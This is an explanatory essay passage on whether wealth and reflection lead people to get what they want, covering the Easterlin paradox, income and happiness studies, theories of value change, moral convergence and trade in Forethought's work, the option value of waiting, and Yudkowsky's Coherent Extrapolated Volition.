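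The moral questions matter more for outcome convergence than a list of 40 topics would suggest. A prosperous society can give one person a large garden and another a flat near the theatre, because neither minds what the other has. But the survey's respondents judge whether abortion or divorce is justifiable for anybody. Someone who wants to divorce and someone who wants nobody to divorce can't both be satisfied under the same law, however rich they are. So wealth is least able to give everybody what they want on the issues that most divide rich countries. People may disapprove of divorce without wanting to forbid it, though, and the spread of tolerance would then matter more than agreement.

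### The Easterlin paradox

Happiness surveys test more directly whether richer people are getting what they want. Interviewers might ask someone how satisfied she is with her life on a scale from 0 to 10, or how she feels at that moment. Neither question measures exactly whether the world matches her preferences, since she could be cheerful while living under a government she hates. But if growth were steadily giving people more of what they want, we would expect their answers to improve.

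In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that, in surveys taken at any given time, richer people in a country say they are happier than poorer people. He also found that average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen between 1946 and 1970, even though Americans had become much richer.

One explanation is that people judge their incomes against those of others. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

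*S* = *a* ln(*y*) − *b* ln(*ȳ*)

where *y* is her own income and *ȳ* is the average income around her. If only her income doubles, she gains 0.69*a*. If everyone's income doubles, she gains 0.69(*a* − *b*), which is nothing at all if *a* and *b* are equal. Economic growth would then be like everybody in a stadium standing up to see better. People may also simply get used to what they have, with much the same result.

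The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008, using data from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries were considerably more satisfied on average than people in poor ones, which would not be expected if only relative income mattered. Income and satisfaction were about as strongly related across countries as among individuals within a country. Average satisfaction was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher in a country with twice the income of another. Stevenson and Wolfers also found that satisfaction had risen with growth in several European countries, and that changes in survey wording had hidden a rise in Japan.

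The United States remained an exception. American income per head roughly doubled between the early 1970s and the middle of the 2000s, which should have raised happiness by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation, but average happiness did not rise. Easterlin replied that happiness moves with income over a few years, falling in recessions and recovering afterwards, but that countries that grow faster do not become happier faster over ten years or more. His most striking case was China, where the economy grew enormously between 1990 and 2010 but people were no more satisfied at the end than at the beginning. Satisfaction fell in the first half of the period, as state firms laid off workers and many people lost secure jobs and health care.

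Growth in China came with upheaval, and the lost security may have cancelled out much of the benefit of higher incomes. The Chinese case therefore doesn't show that income was useless to the people who gained it. But an optimist who expects automation to make people rich should take the case seriously, because automation might also raise incomes while making people less secure.

### How much difference money makes

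Later research has challenged the once common belief that happiness stops rising at a moderate income. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day feelings did not improve with income above about $75,000 a year, although their overall judgement of their lives did. The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth later used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found no such limit.

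Killingsworth and Kahneman then investigated together why they had disagreed, with Barbara Mellers mediating. In 2023 they reported that both had been partly right. Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For most others it continued to rise, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above that point. Kahneman and Deaton's questions were so easy for contented people to answer positively that the answers revealed misery but not differences between fairly happy and very happy people.

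The effect was real but small. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09. The typical person in a household earning $250,000 was about five points happier on a 100-point scale than one in a household earning $15,000, or slightly more than one point for each doubling of income. If the pattern continued, someone who became a thousand times richer would gain about 12 points, though it can't continue forever because the scale stops at 100.

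These are comparisons between people, and cheerful people may find it easier to earn money. Lotteries avoid this problem, since luck decides who wins. In Sweden, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found that winning an extra $100,000 raised people's satisfaction with their lives by about 0.04 standard deviations, and that the gain had not faded more than a decade later. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. So money does seem to make people more satisfied, even in the long run. But a lottery makes the winner richer while her neighbours' wealth stays the same, so it doesn't show what happens when everybody gets richer.

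Some newer findings complicate the picture for people with the most and the least money. In 2024 Killingsworth reported that millionaires and billionaires were considerably more satisfied than people earning several hundred thousand dollars a year, which suggests that satisfaction keeps rising with money up to very high levels, if it levels off at all. That year Galbraith and colleagues published a survey of nearly 3,000 people with very little cash in 19 small communities around the world, many of them Indigenous. Respondents rated their lives at 6.8 out of 10 on average, about the same as people in many rich countries. These communities may have other things that people want, such as land, relatives nearby and a place in village life, which growth elsewhere can destroy. Their members may also use the rating scale differently.

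Overall, the evidence supports a modest version of the optimists' claim. Richer people are usually more satisfied with their lives, and researchers have not yet found a clear income level at which the gains stop. But each doubling of income adds only a little satisfaction, and a society can double its income without its members reporting any improvement.

### Why values changed

The surveys cover only four decades, so predicting the next few centuries requires knowing what caused the changes. Forethought considers three explanations for the spread of liberal values and thinks none gives much reason to expect further progress.

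The spread of liberal values may have been a historical accident. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they might be more authoritarian. These guesses can't be tested directly, but surveys give them some support. Hong Kong became as rich as Canada without adopting the same moral views, and people who lived under communist rule still hold different values from others with similar incomes. If historical events made that much difference, wealth can't have been the only influence on values.

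Pressure from powerful countries may also have spread liberal values. Many countries abolished slavery because Britain pushed them to, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. Globalisation gave states more reasons to conform, because a country that seems barbaric to its neighbours may find it harder to trade and be more likely to end up in a war. Most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago. If so, the world's future values depend heavily on which countries are powerful, and Western countries' loss of some of their influence might explain the recent divergence in values.

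The third explanation is that industrial economies reward liberal values. The historian Ian Morris developed a broad version of it in his 2015 book *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. He argues that the way a society gets its energy favours certain kinds of organisation, and that people adopt values suited to them. Foragers on the move own little and can easily walk away from a bully, so they tend to value equality, though they accept a fair amount of violence. Farming societies needed rulers, landlords and forced labour, and most people in them thought hierarchy was natural. Societies that burn fossil fuels need educated workers who can move between jobs and customers who can buy what they make. People in these societies have come to value equality again and to condemn violence more strongly than foragers or farmers.

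There are exceptions, such as ancient Athens, a farming society in which male citizens governed themselves as equals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard replied to Morris that explaining why people hold a value doesn't show whether it is right. Farmers may have believed in kings because kings were useful, and still been wrong. But if Morris is roughly correct, useful values tend to prevail whether or not they are right.

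Morris and Inglehart both connect liberal values to modern economies, but they would expect different things if people became very rich and their work was no longer needed. Inglehart thinks people are liberal because they are secure, so those with a generous and dependable income should stay liberal. Morris thinks liberal values have lasted because societies that educate and free their workers do well. If machines did the work, hierarchical societies might do just as well, and liberal values could gradually lose ground even among people who had everything they needed. Forethought raises the same worry about a world where human labour has no economic value.

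The Gulf states come closest to a test, since oil made them rich without requiring most of their citizens to work in industry. Jackson and Medvedev observe that wealth has not made some Middle Eastern countries less religious and has sometimes gone with greater religiosity. One might expect this from Morris's theory, but Jackson and Medvedev suggest other explanations, including that these countries have not been rich for long enough, or that Islam became central to Arab identity after colonial rule. Inglehart's theory is also less encouraging if Hanson is right that our descendants will eventually be poor, because they would lose the security it depends on.

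### Judging the past by the present

People who judge the past by today's values will nearly always find progress, so the appearance of long improvement is weak evidence that values will keep improving. Even if moral opinion had changed at random for a thousand years, people at the end could look back and see their ancestors gradually approaching their own views. A medieval bishop might see the same changes as a long decline.

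The moral record of the past two centuries looks more mixed when judged by a standard that doesn't simply repeat modern opinion. Total utilitarians would probably welcome the end of slavery, but Forethought points out that they might count the fall in family size as an enormous loss. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, more than a billion people might be living in the United States today, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Utilitarians might also object to the great increase in imprisonment and to excessive caution about nuclear power and new medicines. Few people mention such things when they list the period's moral achievements, and saying that society has become worse in an unfashionable respect can draw disapproval.

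Moral progress can still be real. Freed slaves and women who gained the vote knew for themselves that their lives had improved, and their testimony is better evidence than the approval of later generations. But people who were never born because families became smaller cannot testify, and careful people still disagree about whether their absence is a loss.

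## Whether people would agree after reflection, or could bargain instead

Surveys record what people think now, and some of their disagreements might disappear if they knew more. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because one expects families to put pressure on elderly relatives and the other doesn't. If a neighbouring country legalised it and they both studied the results, they might come to agree without either changing their values. Someone who thinks most moral disagreement is like this can expect people to agree more as they learn more.

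### Agreement on useful things

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) doubt that people's values are as similar as they seem. People agree about health and money partly because both help with almost any aim, and this agreement could end once technology lets people pursue their final aims directly.

Suppose Ruth is a hedonist, while Paul thinks a life goes well when a person gets what she wants. Both are looking after a woman with severe migraines. Ruth wants to cure her because the migraines hurt, and Paul because she wants to be rid of them. They will probably also agree that she should have a better flat and more time with her friends.

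But suppose they could redesign her mind. Ruth might put her in a state of uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Paul might give her many strong preferences and the means to satisfy them, even if she felt little pleasure. Each would think the other had thrown away most of what could have made her life good.

Forethought imagines people with different moral views listing the improvements they want, in order of priority. Curing easily treatable diseases and ending extreme poverty might come near the top of everyone's list. Further down, the lists would stop overlapping, and eventually people might have to choose between one side's best future and the other's.

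This is a good reason not to conclude that people who agree now will agree later, but it doesn't show that they will conflict. Ruth and Paul can each live as they like if neither minds how the other lives. They would have more trouble if they had to decide something together, such as what kinds of minds to create.

### Reflection as a walk

Thinking harder might bring people to agree, but it could also move them further apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go, but if they walk 100 miles, even a small difference in direction can leave them far apart. People's views may be fairly close today partly because hardly anyone has reflected for long.

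Forethought suggests modelling each person's reflection as Brownian motion, the path of something that keeps moving in random directions. After a time *t*, a person's expected distance from the start is proportional to √*t*, and the expected distance between two people is √2 times as large. Reflecting for 100 times as long would therefore leave them ten times as far apart. Moorhouse admits choosing two dimensions arbitrarily to suit a diagram, but views would also drift apart with more.

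However, people who expect agreement usually think that reflection draws views towards a particular answer, which a random walk does not do. Suppose that two people's views are points on a line, and that each year of reflection moves each of them by a random step with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 years they would typically be about 141 units apart. Now suppose that good arguments also move each of them 1% of the way towards the truth every year. The typical distance between them would level off at about 10 units. The same would happen if bad arguments moved them both towards the same mistake.

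People can come to agree partly because they face the same facts. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, an online essay, gives the example of the Chinese government telling Cuba to adopt market reforms. If markets are the best solution to some problem, people who pay attention to results will eventually use them, whatever their ideology.

But some disagreements might survive any amount of evidence. In the essay's simplified version of an old Chinese debate, a Confucian thinks people's natural tendencies are bad and traditional rites improve them, while a Taoist thinks the tendencies are good and the rites spoil them. Both positions are consistent, and a person's preference may depend on whether she cares more about perfection or self-expression. If superintelligent versions of both thinkers examined themselves and saw no reason to change, reflection would lead to at least two different conclusions.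 Similarly, one person might conclude that a universe without life is best because nobody suffers in it, and another that happy lives should fill the universe.

*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* treats part of this as a question for psychology. It asks whether a series of arguments, each of which a person accepts, could lead her to a radically different moral view that she is satisfied with. Researchers could study this by taking people who start with different views and seeing where they end up, although no experiment on humans could last as long as the reflection MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind.

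Advanced AI might make such reflection possible. Forethought expects that each person could eventually run billions of simulations of themselves, each reflecting for millions of years. This should remove many factual and logical errors. It could also make people's views diverge, because they might choose AI advisers with different training or redesign their own minds in different ways.

People might also ignore the results of such reflection. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and to ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. Suppose a man is about to buy his wife a birthday present when he learns that, after countless years of reflection, he would give the money to strangers. He would probably buy the present anyway. His wiser self could try to explain, but Forethought suggests this might be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest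 in 2500 BC.

### If there are moral facts

MacAskill and Moorhouse's more general argument is that we shouldn't count on people agreeing and acting accordingly, whether or not there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Moral realists believe there are such facts, and antirealists deny it.

If moral realism is true, the correct moral view could be far from what people already want, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people would find it quite alien. It might, for example, require them to give up most of what they own for the sake of minds they could barely understand.

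Whether people would act on this view depends partly on whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. Internalists think they do, so nobody can sincerely believe stealing is wrong without becoming at least somewhat more reluctant to steal. If so, people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to learn the moral truth, just as some people avoid being told how much they ought to give to charity. Externalists think someone can hold such a belief without being motivated by it at all. If they are right, everyone might learn the moral truth but few might act on it.

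A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) replies that a dictator might learn what was valuable and not care, or might make sure he never heard the arguments. People who expected to change their minds could even irreversibly commit their resources to their present aims.

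The claim that moral truth would seem alien needs more support. If people can perceive moral facts at all, their present views should already be partly right. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes the related objection that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume people would discover moral truth by reflecting. If people instead discover it through a moral sense, more reflection might not help much, and an AI adviser without that sense could mislead them.

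Goldstein and Salib doubt that people could avoid moral truth for long without some loss. Someone who retreats to the desert to protect his convictions may die there without passing them on. If he goes out to preach, he can win followers, but he may also meet someone who changes his mind. In a liberal society, people have to engage with others' values to get much done. Goldstein and Salib find versions of this idea in John Stuart Mill, John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas, and conclude that competition would favour moral progress.

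They acknowledge that their argument holds only if open debate favours true ideas over ideas that are merely good at spreading. One reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary was hopeful about this, and suggested that a few people who looked for moral truth could gradually change everyone else's views through slight but steady influence. Moorhouse replied that bad moral views might spread more easily, even among people who were very good at abstract reasoning. The reader thought that being true was at least unlikely to make a view spread less easily, unless the truth turned out to be very complicated.

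People may also lose much less by avoiding an argument than by moving to the desert. A company could trade with the whole world while refusing to discuss whether its digital workers were suffering, and it might make more money by refusing. Debate would also achieve little if people accepted its conclusions but didn't care. Goldstein and Salib give a good reason to expect some moral progress in open societies, but mainly on questions where people lose something by being wrong.

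### If there are no moral facts

Now suppose antirealism is true. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, which in its simplest form holds that one outcome is better than another, for a given person, if she prefers it. On this view, what is good for her is close to what she already wants, but other people want other things. Even two people with identical characters have different preferences, because each cares especially that she herself doesn't starve.

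A more sophisticated subjectivist would go by idealised preferences, meaning what people would want after ideal reflection. People might then agree if there were one correct way to reflect, but someone who doubts that morality is objective has little reason to think that a method of reflection could be objectively correct. If people choose their own methods, they have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity in a theory, and how far to move from their present views. They could choose differently and reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake.

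People would also have to agree in great detail about what is valuable. Suppose two people both become utilitarians who think only pleasure matters. They still need to agree on which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Forethought thinks relying on shared human preferences here would be like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

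Small chances of disagreement add up over many questions. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have a 35% chance of agreeing on all of them. For 50 questions, the chance is about 0.5%. But this matters only if a single wrong answer can spoil the future. Someone who would be happy with many different futures could lose on several questions without much regret.

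An antirealist might reply that everyone is drawn to pleasure and tries to avoid pain, which gives them something to converge on. Forethought answers that people also value experiences they find partly unpleasant, such as intense exercise or sad films. Other readers said they expected that, after reflection, they would still want other people to get what they want. Forethought doubts this because reflection could change everyone enormously. It compares such hopes to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

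The readers' reply is stronger if the question is whether people will get what they want rather than whether they will achieve the best possible future. People can agree much more easily on a general wish to let others live as they choose than on a detailed theory of the best experiences, and they could share that wish while disagreeing about a great deal else.

The dilemma also casts doubt on the common view that humans would agree with one another after reflection but aliens and AIs would not agree with us. Forethought argues that human nature is not specific enough to lead everyone to exactly the same view. If something else led everyone there, such as overwhelmingly strong arguments, it would probably persuade many aliens and AIs too.

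Christiano was more hopeful. He guessed that a future based on humanity's combined long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse, by his standards, than one based on his own. He expected most people to favour reflection and their conclusions not to vary too widely. He also cares less about values he holds only because of accidents in his life, and he thinks he owes his peers some support for their values in return for their support for his. Both attitudes make him more willing to accept a future that other people have helped to choose.

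These are one person's impressions, and losing nine-tenths of the possible value would still be an enormous loss. Christiano also assumes that people bargain successfully, so his guess doesn't depend only on how similar their values turn out to be.

### Bargains between people who disagree

Annie cares a lot about recycling, and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop dropping litter, both think the world has improved, although neither has changed the other's mind. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this moral trade, an exchange between parties with different values that each judges to make the world better. One party can also offer money, for instance by paying the owner of a caged bird to set it free.

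Forethought's division of space, in which a common-sense majority takes the Milky Way and total utilitarians take the other galaxies, would be a moral trade on a vast scale. Suppose that the utilitarians have 1% of the influence, and that ten billion other galaxies are within reach. Let the majority's satisfaction be

0.999*m* + 0.001*g*

where *m* is its share of the Milky Way and *g* is its share of the other galaxies. The utilitarians care only about how many galaxies they get.

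If each group takes its share of everything, the majority gets 99% of the Milky Way and 99% of the other galaxies, so its satisfaction is 0.99. The utilitarians get 1% of what they want. If the majority instead takes the whole Milky Way and leaves the other galaxies to the utilitarians, its satisfaction rises to 0.999. The utilitarians then get all but one ten-billionth of what they want, about a hundred times as much as before.

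The majority could demand more in return, since the utilitarians gain so much. It might keep a tenth of the other galaxies, or make the utilitarians promise to do nothing there that the majority finds repugnant. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, Moorhouse describes a person who would be content with a deal like this, because she wants her own part of the universe to be as she likes it and the rest to be free of things she considers morally repugnant.

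The trade would work less well if the majority cared about what happened far away. Moorhouse says that some people think a great future must remain recognisably human, while others think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with AI successors in charge. People who care only about what happens on Earth could easily reach a deal with the second group, but those who want every galaxy to be human could not.

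People can gain from trade in other ways too. Some may want rocky planets to live on, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some will risk taking a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled, while others will give up more for a safer one. People can also use the same resources for different aims. If one person cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom, a society of blissful and wise people could suit them both.

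A minority can achieve a lot if others would have to give up little to provide what it wants. For example, if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it while giving up almost nothing, the few who care a great deal could pay them to do so. Forethought also expects AI to help by finding good deals and enforcing contracts between parties who don't trust each other.

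*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that moral trade is important only if some people, but not everyone, have both correct moral views and significant power, a combination it considers very specific and perhaps unlikely. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to reach the morally best future. But if the aim is for people to get what they want, trade helps anyone with unusual preferences, whether or not their moral views are correct.

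### When both sides want everything

The bargain over the Milky Way works because the majority is nearly satisfied with a single galaxy. Now suppose two groups have linear preferences and don't care when or where they get their resources. Each wants to build as many temples as possible, but to a different god. If either group gives up a galaxy, it loses as many temples as the other gains. If they start with half the galaxies each, no trade would leave both better off.

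Two groups with different aims might do better if they could find a use of resources that served both. Suppose each group values a shared use at a fraction *h* of what it would get from its own favourite use. If they start with half the galaxies each and pool everything, each group's satisfaction changes from 0.5 to *h*. A blissful and wise society might have an *h* of 0.8, so both groups would gain by creating it. For a temple shared by two jealous gods, *h* would be close to zero.

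People with similar values may have less to offer each other in a bargain than people with very different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob agree that worship is important but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob would probably each gain more from a deal with Claudia than with each other.

The timing of a bargain matters because linear preferences may become more common as people get richer. People who bargain while they still need homes and medicine may be satisfied once they have them, but if they wait until they are immensely rich, they may want galaxies.

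Goldstein and Salib reply that this reasoning treats the total amount of resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Every year of delay puts more of the universe out of reach, so better engines would save resources for both. Even after every galaxy had an owner, inventions could help owners do more with what they had. A much less advanced civilisation could also take part by concentrating on whatever it was least bad at, which would free the others to do what they did best.

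If two groups could each reach 40 galaxies alone, but 120 together by sharing technology, an equal split would give each group 60, or 50% more than it would have had alone. So Goldstein and Salib are right that groups with linear preferences can still gain from trade. But each group considers the other group's use of 60 galaxies nearly worthless, so each still gets only half of what the two could have achieved for its aims, whereas both groups in the Milky Way example got nearly everything. The gains from invention might also run out if people eventually discovered every useful technology, though Goldstein and Salib think there may be no limit to what people can discover.

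### Threats and concentrated power

Trade usually benefits both sides because either can refuse and be no worse off than before, whereas refusing a threat can leave someone worse off. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he pays, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat.

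If people did carry out threats, the damage could be much greater. Let *q* be the share of all resources that goes into carrying them out, and let *w* be how much a bad outcome counts compared with a good one that uses the same resources. If everything else goes to the best possible uses, the value of the future is

(1 − *q*) − *wq*

where 1 is the value of the best possible future. Suppose that *q* is 1%. If good and bad count equally, the future keeps 98% of its value. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, it is worth slightly less than nothing. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things such as suffering should count between four and ten times as much as good ones, which would leave between 89% and 95%. But at ten times, the future would be worth less than nothing if *q* rose to 10%.

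Laws against extortion might help, but Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would last. Existing laws forbid threats of violence but not every way of pressuring someone by distressing them, and it may be hard to say which ways they should forbid. There is little public research on this, partly because people worry that spreading it could make threats more likely. Forethought says it hasn't studied the problem in depth either, so its warning is more a reason to investigate than an estimate of the danger.

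Concentrated power can spoil a bargain by leaving most people out of it. Suppose that 1% of people hold a particular moral view, and that the view will count in a bargain only if at least one person who holds it takes part. If 1,000 people chosen at random make the decisions, the group will almost certainly include someone who holds the view. The chance is 63% with 100 people, about 10% with ten, and 1% with a single ruler.

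One reader pointed out that a small group could also, by chance, have an unusually large share of people with good values. But if trade lets even a few such people achieve most of what they want, groups with many of them would not make up for groups with none. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument he had in mind. The reader added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average, so treating the group as a random draw may be too optimistic.

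Even when power is shared widely, a majority can forbid what a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may already be happening. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider among the best things money can buy.

### What the 5–10% estimate measures

MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will achieve about 5–10% of the value it could have. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the figure below 1%. He raised it to nearly 10% because of the arguments about partial agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly after studying them in more depth. By survival he means that humanity avoids both extinction and other near-total losses of value this century, such as a permanent loss of control to AI.

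Forethought measures value on a scale on which extinction in the near future counts as zero and the best feasible future counts as 100%. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well Forethought thinks things could go. A future is worth 10%, for example, if it is just as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

The 5–10% estimate is an average over many possible futures, not the chance that things go well or the share of people who will get what they want. The average would be 7% if there were a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a 93% chance of one worth nothing. It would also be 7% if people who wanted to do the most good were certain to get 7% of all resources and everyone else used theirs for things of no value.

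Christiano's guess of a tenfold loss corresponds to 10%, the top of MacAskill's range, but the two figures provide little support for each other because they measure different things. Christiano was comparing a bargain among human values with getting his own way.

MacAskill's estimate also leaves out s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), an omission he calls a big caveat. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the essay series for neglecting futures that are worse than nothing. Including them could change the result a great deal. If the average were otherwise 7%, a 5% chance of a future as bad as the best feasible one is good would bring it below 2%.

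A future with a very low score could still give people nearly everything they want. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free to live almost as they please, and no longer at war. A total utilitarian might score it at far less than 1%, because almost all of the reachable universe would be left without happy lives. Moorhouse warns against thinking of such a future as barren, since its joy and freedom would be real and could be far greater than anything people have experienced so far.

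## Finding out what people want before decisions become permanent

Many people today would probably be glad to live in Forethought's common-sense utopia, but nobody has tried it. People who have only known lives of 80 or 90 years can't be sure they would want to live for 1,000, and those who have always had to earn a living may be badly wrong about how they would feel if they never had to work again. Ageing and limited money have shaped their preferences, which might change a great deal without those limits.

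Mistakes about what people want matter much less when decisions can be reversed. Someone who dislikes her new flat can move. But if people divide up the galaxies for good, or design children who will never question their parents' values, they may be stuck with their first guess. Before making such decisions, they could learn what they want through experience, experiment, argument and reflection, a process called preference discovery. How much they could learn this way depends partly on where preferences come from.

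### Where preferences come from

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice to find them. Someone facing an unfamiliar choice may act on impulse at first. If she makes similar choices repeatedly, sees the results and has something to gain from choosing well, her choices should become more consistent and come closer to what she wanted all along.

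Economists have used coffee mugs to test whether people value things more once they own them. In experiments that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published in 1990, students who had just received a mug wanted roughly twice as much to sell it as other students would pay for one. The mugs were given out at random, so the two groups should have valued them about equally. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave participants training, paid practice and anonymity, and found no significant gap. John List had earlier found that ordinary visitors to a sports-memorabilia show were reluctant to swap an item they had just received for another of similar value, but experienced dealers swapped readily.

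Other experiments count against the hypothesis. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated Plott and Zeiler's procedure and found that a gap remained for simple gambles, though not for mugs. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden ran repeated auctions in which people's bids drifted towards the prices from earlier rounds. People became more consistent, but partly because they followed the market rather than because they learned what a gamble was worth to them.

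A different view is that people often have no preference until they have to choose, and then construct one from whatever is in front of them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, and to say whether they would pay that much for various goods. The students then bid real money. Those with numbers in the top fifth bid $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth bid $16. Yet nearly all of them bid more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball. A researcher who checked only whether the bids were consistent might therefore have thought they showed what the goods were really worth to the students, even though an irrelevant number had influenced every price.

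People may also adapt their preferences to their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, although widows in India were generally worse off. A society can appear to give people everything they want because they have stopped wanting what they can't have.

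Each of the three accounts could be right about different preferences. A child who tries olives ten times may discover that she likes them, while her idea of a fair price for a keyboard comes from the first price she sees. Her ambitions may depend on what girls in her town usually do. More practice should help her find out whether she likes olives, but it may only make her idea of a fair price more consistent. It won't change her ambitions much unless she sees other kinds of life.

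The experiments also let people trade mugs several times in an hour and see what they had gained or lost. The largest decisions, such as what kind of civilisation to have, don't allow this kind of learning because nobody can make them several times and compare the results.

### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill recommended the closest a society can come to this. He thought that as long as people are imperfect, there should be "different experiments of living", and people should test the worth of different ways of life by trying them. He distrusted custom because it may be based on narrow experience, or may suit most people but not everyone. He also thought that people who follow even a good custom only because it is the custom do little to develop their judgement. And when a few unusual people find a better way to live, he argued, everyone else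 can copy them.

Mill also saw the problem of adaptation. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he argued that nobody could know women's nature while women had only ever lived under men's power, and that what people called their nature was largely the result of how society had treated them. On this view, finding out what women wanted would have required not only asking them but also giving them education, property and a choice of occupations, and then waiting to see what they did with them.

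Suppose twenty families move into a building where they share meals and childcare. If they can leave easily and talk honestly about how it went, their neighbours can learn from them at little risk. But families who volunteer for this probably like company more than most, so their happiness doesn't show that everyone would enjoy it. The effects on their children may take thirty years to appear. And some experiments change people so much that their approval is hard to interpret, such as when someone enters a machine that produces bliss and never wants to come out.

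Individual freedom isn't always enough for people to find out what they want, either. Most of the students who used TikTok wanted to live without it only if the others left too, so no student could try that alone. A whole university would have to try giving it up, perhaps after a vote, and some students would have to take part against their will.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting has a value that people can estimate, at least in a simple case. Suppose they must choose permanently between futures A and B. They think A is right for them with a probability of 0.6 and B with a probability of 0.4. The right future is worth 100 and the wrong one 20. If they fix A now, they can expect

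0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

If they wait until their judgement is 90% reliable, they can expect

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92

The difference of 24 is what they gain by keeping the choice open, called the option value of waiting. Waiting is therefore better unless it reduces the value of whatever they finally choose by more than 26%.

Somebody else might also act first. If there is a chance *p* that another group fixes an outcome worth 20 in the meantime, waiting is worth

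92(1 − *p*) + 20*p*

This falls below 68 when *p* is more than one third. If waiting also loses 10% of the value, people can accept only about a 24% chance that somebody else acts first.

If the risk that somebody else acts first is 1% a year, the total risk reaches one third after about 40 years. At 0.1% a year, that takes about 400 years. People who expect to need centuries of thought would therefore have to make the world very safe first. They would also have to be right that thinking will help. If they end up only 70% reliable, waiting is worth 76, and losing slightly more than a tenth of the value would make waiting a mistake.

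A pause would harm some people more than others. If it held up medical research for 40 years, a woman of 70 would probably die before it ended, while people born later would benefit from a better decision. A pause could also make a bargain harder to reach if linear preferences become more common as people get richer.

The example also assumes that everyone needs the same future. Suppose instead that A suits 60% of people and B suits the other 40%. Fixing A for everyone gives an average of 68, and waiting longer won't make A suit the rest. But if each person can choose and nine in ten choose correctly, the average is 92. In that case people need a way for A and B to exist side by side, rather than a single answer.

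### Asking an AI what people would want

An AI might save people centuries of reflection by working out what they would want at the end of it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's "volition" is to have box B, even though he asked for A.

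In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve. He says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but that is an excuse, and his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. The AI would have to consider the person Fred wishes he were as well as the facts he doesn't know.

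Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely capable AI should do this for the whole of humanity and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. It would estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, since people who reflected alone in padded cells might reach very different conclusions. He identified three things that should make the AI more cautious:

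- Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
- Muddle is how far they contradict one another, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he is now.

The AI could give more weight to a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people than to a weak, muddled one held by 60%. It would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake on those grounds, but probably should stop us from destroying the cheesecake we have.

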